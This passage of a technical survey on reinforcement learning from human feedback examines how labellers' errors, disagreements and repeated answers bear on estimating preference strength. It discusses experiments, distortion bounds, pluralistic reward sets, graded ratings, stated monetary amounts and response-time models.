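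One result suggests that human errors depend on the size of the gap. In *Q\*bert*, where the player earns points by covering tiles, the reward learned from people was no different whether the agent covered one tile or two in a short clip, while the reward learned from simulated labels was. Over longer stretches of play, both rewards agreed well with the score. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Hero*. People apparently missed small differences but noticed large ones, although these labels don't show how quickly the errors fell as the differences grew.

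### Changing the comparison without changing the rewards

If the error rate measured only preference strength, it would change only if the rewards changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the delivery game to test whether three methods could get people to choose according to the partial-return or the regret model while the taught rewards stayed fixed.

In the first experiment, people saw each clip's score or its "opportunity cost" (its regret) but weren't told to use the number. In the second, people were trained to calculate one of these quantities, with practice pairs and feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the last group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

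Two follow-up experiments moved the trained people to a new game set in space and added tunnels that send the van to a random place. In the tunnel game, an additional question ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") was meant to measure the change in expected return, which includes luck.

| Method | Target | People (method / control) | Did labels fit the target better? | Did agents learn better rewards? |
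|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, then new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
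| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of the question as relatively small, and they judged the results in the last column by eye. The p-values for the small groups are also weaker evidence than they look, because the tests compare labels rather than people. Each person gave about 50 labels, so a few people with unusual habits can shift hundreds of them. The researchers also filtered the groups unevenly in the training experiment, removing 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret.

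Even so, showing people a number or training them clearly changed their answers. A larger share of labels matched an error-free version of the target model, so the error rate under that model fell even though the rewards were the same. Training also made people less likely to answer "can't tell". The control group gave that answer 27 times in 500, compared with 9 times for those trained on regret and 3 times for those trained on partial returns. Inferring preference strength from the error rate would therefore make the trained people appear to care more about the same differences.

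People seemed to find regret the more natural standard. When asked how much they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on partial returns averaged 4.2. In the space game, the untrained group's labels fitted the regret model better than the labels of people trained on partial returns fitted the partial-return model. But regret was harder to calculate. People trained on it had more trouble concentrating in that experiment, which may be why their labels fitted the regret model no better than the untrained group's did.

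Training on partial returns within the same game made the labels more consistent but the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute the worse rewards to limits on what partial-return labels can identify. Only 72 of the 500 pairs had a clip that ended early, so the labels may have left the constant poorly determined. Training may also have removed some of the errors that would have shown how large the differences were.

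### What labellers expect the agent to do

The regret model assumes that people judge a clip as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, but a labeller may expect the agent to make mistakes. Suppose a car earns 2 more points by taking a fast route than a slow one, and loses 100 if it crashes. A labeller who expects a 1% chance of a crash on the fast route prefers that route by 1 point. A labeller with the same values who expects a 5% chance prefers the slow route by 3 points, which is an error under the regret model.

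In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs change people's labels. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip was faster and the other more cautious.

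People who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the bad driving is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

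These figures come from a selected group too. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of them to leave 46 in each group. To pass, people had to strongly prefer normal driving to hitting a guardrail and to running a red light, and also report extreme confidence, so the 113 who failed didn't all choose the wrong clip. The analysis also kept only answers given with extreme confidence, which probably excluded many of the close calls where a small change in belief matters most.

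In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, agents usually earned more when the labeller was right about their ability. An agent that made no random moves earned an average of 7.9 points when the labeller assumed this, and 3.5 when the labeller assumed that half its moves were random. An agent that made half its moves at random earned −7.4 when the labeller assumed this, and −8.5 when the labeller assumed no random moves. One exception was an agent with 10% random moves, which learned best from a labeller who assumed none.

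### Which curves fit human choices

The clearest result from the delivery game is that no link function based on partial return alone can describe people's choices, because those choices varied even when the difference in partial return was fixed. One based on regret describes them better, but people also favoured vans that started closer to the destination.

Choices in the dice bets became more consistent as the offer moved away from the point of indifference, so a constant error rate is a poor model of people there. The evidence for clips is weaker. The plotted choice shares and the *Q\*bert* result both suggest that errors become less common as the difference grows, but the regret loss of 0.57 doesn't establish this, because a constant error rate of 26% would give the same loss. Knox and colleagues have published their labels, so anyone can check by sorting them by the difference in regret.

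A logistic curve that approaches 100% fits the 50 people who passed both checks. It can't describe the 85 who passed the quiz, unless everyone who preferred a sheep collision had misunderstood the game. For people who haven't been screened this way, it is safer to assume a curve that levels off below 100%.

These experiments can't show whether the curve is logistic or normal. Knox and colleagues had far too few labels per pair to separate the two at moderate differences, and at large differences lapses hide the difference between the curves. With a 10% chance of a random answer and the slope that fits the delivery game, people would choose the better clip 94.9% of the time when it is better by 20 points and 95.0% of the time when it is better by 50. Errors in the game could therefore show roughly how much worse brick is than plain road, but hardly whether reaching the destination is worth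 20 points or 50.

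## Annotation records: one person's errors and disagreement between people

In the delivery game, everyone was taught the same rewards and judged by them. People who label chatbot answers instead use their own preferences, and developers usually pool the labels. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour answer A over answer B, the log-odds formula gives a preference strength of 0.85. That number describes a shared preference only if the other 30% of labels are errors, but some or all of them may come from people who prefer B.

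### Three groups with the same split

The table shows three groups of labellers who produce the same labels. They all follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and one point of utility means the same for everyone.

| Group | Preferences | Labels for A | Fitted strength | Average advantage of A | Same answer if the same person labels the pair again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | Everyone prefers A by 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 58% |
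| Firm split | 70% prefer A by 20, 30% prefer B by 20 | 70% | 0.85 | 8 | Nearly 100% |
| Intense minority | 70% prefer A by 8, 30% prefer B by 30 | 70% | 0.85 | −3.4 | Nearly 100% |

In the group with an intense minority, A's average advantage over B is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 30 = −3.4, so B is better on average. A program given only the pooled labels will still rank A higher, and more labels from new people will increase its confidence in that ranking.

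*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how this could happen. A company collects feedback on an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. For the others, that information may decide whether they can afford college. Training on the pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which seriously harms a few users for a small benefit to most.

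The majority's 8-point preference is mild only relative to the minority's 30. If the majority preferred A by 0.85 points, they would often pick B by mistake, and A would get only 49% of the labels. Errors therefore partly protect a minority with a strong preference from being outvoted by a nearly indifferent majority.

Asking the same people again separates the mild consensus from the other two groups. Someone who picks A with probability $p$ gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 58% for $p = 0.7$. If ten people from the mild consensus each label the pair twice, the chance that none changes their answer is 0.4%. The second question has to come late enough that people don't remember their first answer.

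Asking each person the same question a few times can't distinguish the firm split from the intense minority, because almost everyone in both groups gives the same answer each time. People who prefer A by 8 points err about once in 3,000 answers, and people who prefer B by 30 points err about once in ten trillion.

### What dataset "noise" rates measure

Published figures on disagreement and noise in preference data differ in what they compare the labels with. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared labellers with each other, counting the pairs of chatbot answers on which they preferred different answers. It left out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

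*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) concludes from figures in earlier work that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. It counts a label as noisy if the label disagrees with a "ground truth", such as a domain expert's choice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability.

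| Dataset | Who labelled | Compared with | Disagreement or "noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | Other people (4 per pair) | 39% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | People | Other people (3 to 5 per pair) | 24% of pairs |
| MT-Bench | Crowd workers | A ground truth such as experts | 19–37% of labels |
| HH-RLHF | AI systems | A ground truth | About 28–30% of labels |
| HH-RLHF | People | A model | 39% of labels |
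| SHP | People | A model | 48% of labels |
| HelpSteer | People | A model | 3.6% of labels |
| UltraFeedback | AI systems | A model | 6.1% of labels |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI systems | A model | 1.4% of labels |

None of these figures measures how often people's labels go against their own ranking, which is the error rate the theory requires. A crowd worker who disagrees with an expert may have made a mistake or may want something else from a chatbot. A flagged label may be careless, or it may come from a minority whose preferences the model didn't learn. The model may also be bad at predicting the labels. This seems likely for SHP, where the 48% is close to chance.

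Disagreement between people doesn't prove that they have different values either. If four labellers had the same preferences and each independently picked the better answer 88% of the time, they would still fail to be unanimous on 40% of pairs, almost exactly the figure for MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues support their reading by examining why people disagreed in a sample of 50 pairs from each dataset. The length of the answers contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while mistakes in an answer contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than labelling errors. But a visible reason for disagreement doesn't show that each person would make the same choice again. Someone with no firm view on length might prefer the long answer today and the short one tomorrow.

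Developers often take a majority vote before training, which removes the disagreement and records all three of our groups as a unanimous choice of A. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels, the models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues also simulated noisy labels. A ten-point rise in the noise rate lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Random flips and logistic errors had similar effects. Because all the labels came from one reward function, every deviation was an error by design, so the results don't show what happens when 30% of people want something different.

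### When the same person answers twice

To find out how much disagreement comes from individual inconsistency, we can compare how often one person changes their answer with how often two people differ:

$$\text{share from inconsistency} = \frac{\text{chance that one person gives two different answers}}{\text{chance that two people give different answers}}$$

With a 70–30 split, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time. In the mild consensus, one person asked the same question twice also gives different answers 42% of the time, so individual inconsistency explains all the disagreement between people. In the firm split, people almost always repeat their answers, so inconsistency explains almost none of the disagreement.

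Few preference datasets contain the repeated labels this requires. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, collected some. People compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice as before 68% of the time.

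If each person picked the preferred answer with a fixed probability and never reported a tie, 68% agreement would mean that probability was 80%, a strength of about 1.4. People repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". We would expect this pattern if errors fall as preferences get stronger, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent.

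The researchers then tested their reward models only on the "much better" pairs because the others were less consistent. That makes sense if the aim is to predict clear choices, but it removes the pairs whose error rates would be most useful for measuring small differences.

Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study can't compare this inconsistency with disagreement between people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) allows that comparison for a related task, in which people rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between people was modest for similarity of meaning (a Krippendorff's α of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and higher for similarity of form (0.61). But when people rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed, their ratings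 changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, so much of the disagreement seems to be stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also found stable disagreement in a statistical analysis of its case study, where lasting differences between annotators mattered more than ambiguous items.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

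Ghafouri and colleagues found people in the PRISM dataset who had scored the same chatbot answer more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common such inconsistency is.

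The researchers compared scores that the same person gave to near-identical prompts and answers. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). An appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold, but for 43,933 pairs. The larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

The PluriHarms dataset contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request is. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

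In the paper's best-known result, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not use repeated labels to measure inconsistency for this result. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who considers some privacy requests harmless and others terrible will have a high ratio, even if they would give the same ratings again, so the 18.6% figure is not a direct measure of what errors do to a dataset.

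The changed verdicts are also hard to attribute to errors. In simulations with five annotators per request, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The more consistent annotators also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But if permissive people also draw finer distinctions within a theme, filtering removes their point of view as well as any noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

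Their argument bears more directly on preference strength. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. But they object that the same model also covers people with no preference and people whose answers depend on wording or on which option comes first. Suppose 40% of labellers firmly prefer A and the other 60% answer at random. This again produces a 70–30 split and a fitted strength of 0.85, although nobody has a preference of that size. If asked the same question twice, a labeller would change their answer 30% of the time on average, so inconsistency would explain about 71% of the disagreement.

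Repeated labels can't detect every problem. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each person's repeated labels may be consistent even though the two are answering different questions.

### What a single fitted reward represents

With two options, a reward fitted to pooled labels reproduces the share of labels favoring each option. With more options, the difference between two options' rewards also depends on how people compared them with the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins.

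Suppose 70% of people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and 30% rank them B, C, D, A. Nobody makes errors.

| Answer | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| C | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| D | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

The program gives B the highest reward, even though 70% of people prefer A to B. If C and D were not in the dataset, A would come first. Removing them doesn't change people's preference between A and B, so the fitted gap can't be measuring the strength of that preference.

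Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That condition would fail for the Pell Grant, because opinions on the grant vary far more than opinions on other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from unlimited comparisons without information about who made them or what else influenced them.

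Their impossibility proof concerns people who don't err. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much errors help. In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley-Terry model with a shared β. The program fits one reward function to everyone's labels, in effect inventing a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

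$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β = 10 and just under 5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority almost always pick the special answer, and the majority pick it slightly less than half the time. The labels for every pair then split 50–50, so they don't show that the special answer is worth five times as much on average as any other.

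This loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, where an intense preference affects the pooled choice rate only slightly more than a fairly firm one. Near the middle, the curve is almost straight, so the pooled choice rate follows the average difference in utility.

Noisier labellers can therefore make pooled labels more informative. If β were 0.05 in the group with the intense minority, people in the majority would pick A 60% of the time and people in the minority would pick B 82% of the time. A would get 47% of all labels, so the pool would correctly favour B. With about 650 labels, each from a different person, B would get the most labels more than 90% of the time, whereas at β = 1 no number of such labels would reliably favour B.

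Distortion also depends on the training method. Gölz and colleagues show that ordinary reward learning can have about twice the minimum possible distortion when β is large. If the trained model has to stay close to the original, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum by looking for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. These are worst-case results, so ordinary data may lead to much less distortion.

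A program could avoid the loss if it had many independent labels on each pair from every person, but only because the model gives everyone the same β. If β varied, adding up the inferred strengths across people would give careful labellers more influence.

Another way to reduce the loss is to give different users different responses. If half of users want only A and the other half want only B, any fixed choice satisfies half of them, but a system that can identify each user's group can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to many overlapping groups at once, still with one comparison per user. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method's average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information.

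*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that if one policy has to serve everyone, it should maximise the average reward across types of user. Learning such a policy, the paper adds, requires extra information about the annotators.

### Several reward functions instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement between people by training several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, functions with a combined weight of 70% should rank A first.

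In the example with four answers, no single set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits the splits. A beats both B and C 70% of the time, so B and C would have to have equal rewards, yet everyone prefers B to C. Two reward functions, weighted 70% and 30%, fit all the splits exactly. Developers can use multiple reward functions like these to show several answers, let users choose a perspective, or draw a function at random for each response.

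Halpern and colleagues prove that approximate calibration takes only a small set of functions, whose size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where ε is the permitted average squared error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable, so they train the functions one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the splits better than any single function that always names a winner. Such a function has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70–30 pair. But a single Bradley-Terry reward with a gap of 0.85 would fit that pair almost exactly, so this baseline is easier to beat than ordinary reward learning would be.

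The split among a pair's annotators is a rough estimate of the split among people in general. MultiPref has four labels per pair, so if 70% of people prefer A, all four labels will favor A 24% of the time.

Calibration also doesn't recover the strength of preferences. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference on every pair, so they treat the mild consensus as if 30% of people preferred B. A system that sampled from the calibrated set would then give the answer everyone likes slightly less 30% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that different mixtures of people can produce the same splits, and don't try to find the true mixture.

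### When the split is the answer

Sometimes developers need to know the split between labellers itself, and converting it to a preference strength would discard its meaning. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

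If labellers stand in for the designers, disagreement is noise, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. A vote may also be the best method if labellers provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is correct. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the quantity to estimate is the percentage of people who object. A 70–30 split then means that 30% of people object, and there is no hidden consensus to infer from errors. Coyne sees no reason to expect people with different views to agree, so measures of agreement are also a poor test of quality in that case.

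*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) makes a similar case for language data in general. It uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one label can be right.

A split can also be a sign of a conflict that the program has no information about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They combined the labels without including which instruction applied to each. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and compared answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

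Reading a split as public opinion still requires repeated labels, because in the mild consensus 30% of labels favour B even though nobody prefers it. It also matters who the labellers are. Coyne argues that they can have authority over a system only if they are a random or representative sample of the population. The college assistant's customers were mostly well off, so even a perfect record of their preferences would have understated how many students need to hear about the grant.

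## Measuring strength by other means: ratings, response times and stated amounts

An error rate measures preference strength indirectly, and few datasets contain the repeated labels it requires. Researchers have also tried to measure preference strength by asking people how much an improvement is worth to them, asking them to rate how strongly they prefer one option, and timing their answers. If one of these measures works, it could replace the error rate or be used to test whether people err less often when they care more.

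### Asking for an amount of money

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* explains the need for such a signal using an example with two chatbots and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two, so B wins on two of the three prompts. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, A is far better overall.

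The paper proves that no training method can always select the best model using only the ranking of the responses. In the proof, two people agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any such method selects the same model for both, even when they want different ones.

The paper's remedy comes from economics. Labellers state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and the program chooses rewards that minimise

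$$\sum \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the amount for replacing response $y$ with $y'$ on prompt $x$. If someone would pay \$5 for one improvement and \$1 for another, the program tries to make the first gap five times as large as the second. It doesn't need anyone to make a mistake. With amounts for all pairs of responses, this method finds the best model, provided that people answer accurately and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

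Nobody paid in this study, and people may name different amounts when the money is imaginary. If they overstated every amount by the same factor, the relative gaps would still be right. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that a rich labeller wouldn't count for more than a poor one, but this also removes any real difference in how much people care.

Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They reported that each answer took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. The researchers then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, with their variant, CDPO, which trains it on the amounts.

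In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right if the labeller had no preference. This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts carry useful information about trade-offs.

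The second experiment used a reward model's scores as ground truth. CDPO received the exact difference between two scores, while DPO received only the sign of that difference. CDPO achieved 50% higher average reward. DPO's labels contained no errors, so this result doesn't show how well a method could do when labels contain informative errors.

The third experiment trained chatbots on the amounts that people had stated.

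| Measure | Trained on choices (DPO) | Trained on amounts (CDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO lost some accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as the theory predicts. But both methods produced the preferred response only about half the time, so the stated amounts shifted accuracy from style to substance more than they changed the model's overall quality.

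### Does the impossibility result cover noisy labels?

The proof assumes that every label correctly identifies the better response. If people instead make errors that follow a known link function, two people with the same order but different priorities produce different data. Suppose one person values the medical correction at 2 and better spelling at 1, and another values the correction at 1 and the spelling at 2. At β = 1, the first person errs on 12% of labels about the medical correction and 27% of labels about spelling, and the second person's error rates are reversed. About 25 labels on each pair would be enough to tell them apart more than 90% of the time.

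Noisy labels would also settle the example with three prompts. At β = 1, people pick the better spelling 55% of the time and practically always pick the correct medical advice. After 100 medical labels without an error, the 95% lower confidence bound on the gap would be 3.5. These labels couldn't distinguish a gap of 100 from a gap of 10, but even 3.5 is far more than the two smaller improvements combined.

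*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives separate arguments against relying on Bradley-Terry errors to measure preference strength. The strongest is that people would notice an obvious spelling mistake almost every time, just as they would notice dangerous medical advice. They would then choose the better response close to 100% of the time in both cases, although correcting the medical advice matters far more. The same problem arises with Savage's two bicycles, where a small difference is easy to see because everything else is equal. The link function is wrong for such pairs, so their choice rates don't reveal preference strength.

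The paper also treats the distribution of the stated amounts as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because it had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the shape of that distribution can't refute the model, which describes only how answers to the same pair vary and allows any distribution of gaps across different pairs.

The researchers also found that a model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Part of this advantage may arise because only the first model learned the amounts' scale. A fairer comparison would rescale the second model's predictions before calculating the error.

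### Grading a preference

A cheaper option is to ask whether a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better". Meta collected such grades for its Llama 2 models in 2023 and experimented with adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)}}$$

The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the fitted reward gap is 1, the loss on a "significantly better" label is 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin. The gap has to grow to 4 before the loss falls to 0.31. The grades therefore push the fitted rewards further apart when the stated preference is stronger, but the engineers chose the sizes of the margins.

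Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe two other rules of this kind. One multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which is equivalent to repeating the label that many times. The other replaces the four grades with probabilities such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. In effect, this assigns each grade an error rate, although nobody has observed people making errors at those rates. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the rates to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

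Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn from the data where one grade ends and the next begins. In their model, the labeller perceives the difference in reward plus some logistic noise, and the grade depends on which thresholds $\zeta$ the result lies between:

$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or lower}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\zeta_k-\Delta)}}$$

Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The table shows how often a labeller would use each grade for two differences in reward.

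| Grade | Difference of 1 | Difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 5% | 1% |
| Slightly worse | 13% | 2% |
| About equal | 20% | 5% |
| Slightly better | 35% | 19% |
| Much better | 27% | 73% |

Grades can provide information when choices are nearly certain. In the gamble, telling a win worth 11 from one worth 9 takes about 50,000 choices at β = 1. If the line between "better" and "significantly better" happened to lie at a difference of 10, the labeller would use the higher grade 73% of the time for the win worth 11 and 27% of the time for the win worth 9. Seven grades would then be enough to tell the two apart nine times in ten.

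The sizes of the fitted reward gaps still depend on inconsistency in the labels. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every fitted gap falls in the correct interval for its training label, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. No finite scale minimizes the loss in that case, just as with error-free choices, so they add a penalty on large thresholds.

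The researchers tested three versions of the method on two datasets with seven grades, using three language models and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average score in 7 of these 12 comparisons. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with the older rules, with thresholds fitted afterwards, came within one level 49% of the time, and random guessing would do so at most 43% of the time. These results suggest that training the thresholds jointly with the model recovers more of what people meant by their grades.

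Other results are weaker evidence about preference strength than they seem. The new model's ranking errors were on average 87% smaller in size than those of a standard Bradley-Terry model, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. But the scale of rewards is arbitrary, and a model with smaller rewards makes smaller errors. In another test, shifting the grades by one level hardly changed the benchmark scores. These benchmarks measure only the order of responses, so they can't show whether the gaps between rewards are right.

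People also use scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 5. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) measured how much learning such habits improves a program's predictions. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale, and used the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 would answer. They compared a method that averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution with a neural network that could learn, for example, that a certain person tends to give low scores.

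With 11-point answers, the network needed 54% fewer people to predict as well as averaging. When the researchers reduced the same answers to five points, it needed 44% fewer, and with only two points it needed 17 people instead of 18. The network needed a record of who gave each answer and training data from the people it was predicting. The questions were about attitudes rather than pairs of responses, so the study supports learning how each person uses a scale but doesn't test whether grades measure preference strength.

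### Why strong preferences are fast

People answer easy questions faster than hard ones. They are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and researchers have found the same pattern for favourite colours, risky bets and choices between earlier and later payments. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that people take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference.

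The drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology and neuroscience, describes how this could happen. While a person is deciding, evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, but it drifts towards the better option, and drifts faster when the difference between the options is larger. The person answers as soon as the evidence reaches an upper or lower limit, and makes an error if random movement carries it to the wrong one first. Without the response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with β proportional to the distance between the limits.

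The table shows the model's predictions for β = 1 if a decision between two equally good options takes 5 seconds on average.

| Difference in reward | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 s |
| 1 | 73% | 4.6 s |
| 3 | 95% | 3.0 s |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.0 s |
| 20 | more than 99.9999% | 0.5 s |

Times hardly change for small differences, where errors are common. For large differences, errors disappear but times keep falling. The two signals combine in a simple formula. The average evidence at the moment of decision equals the drift multiplied by the average time, and it also equals the limit multiplied by the lead of the better option in the choices. In this example, that gives

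$$\Delta = 10\text{ seconds} \times \frac{\text{share for the better option} - \text{share for the worse option}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same relationship to help a model adapt to new kinds of people. The paper proves that a model cannot always do this from choices alone.

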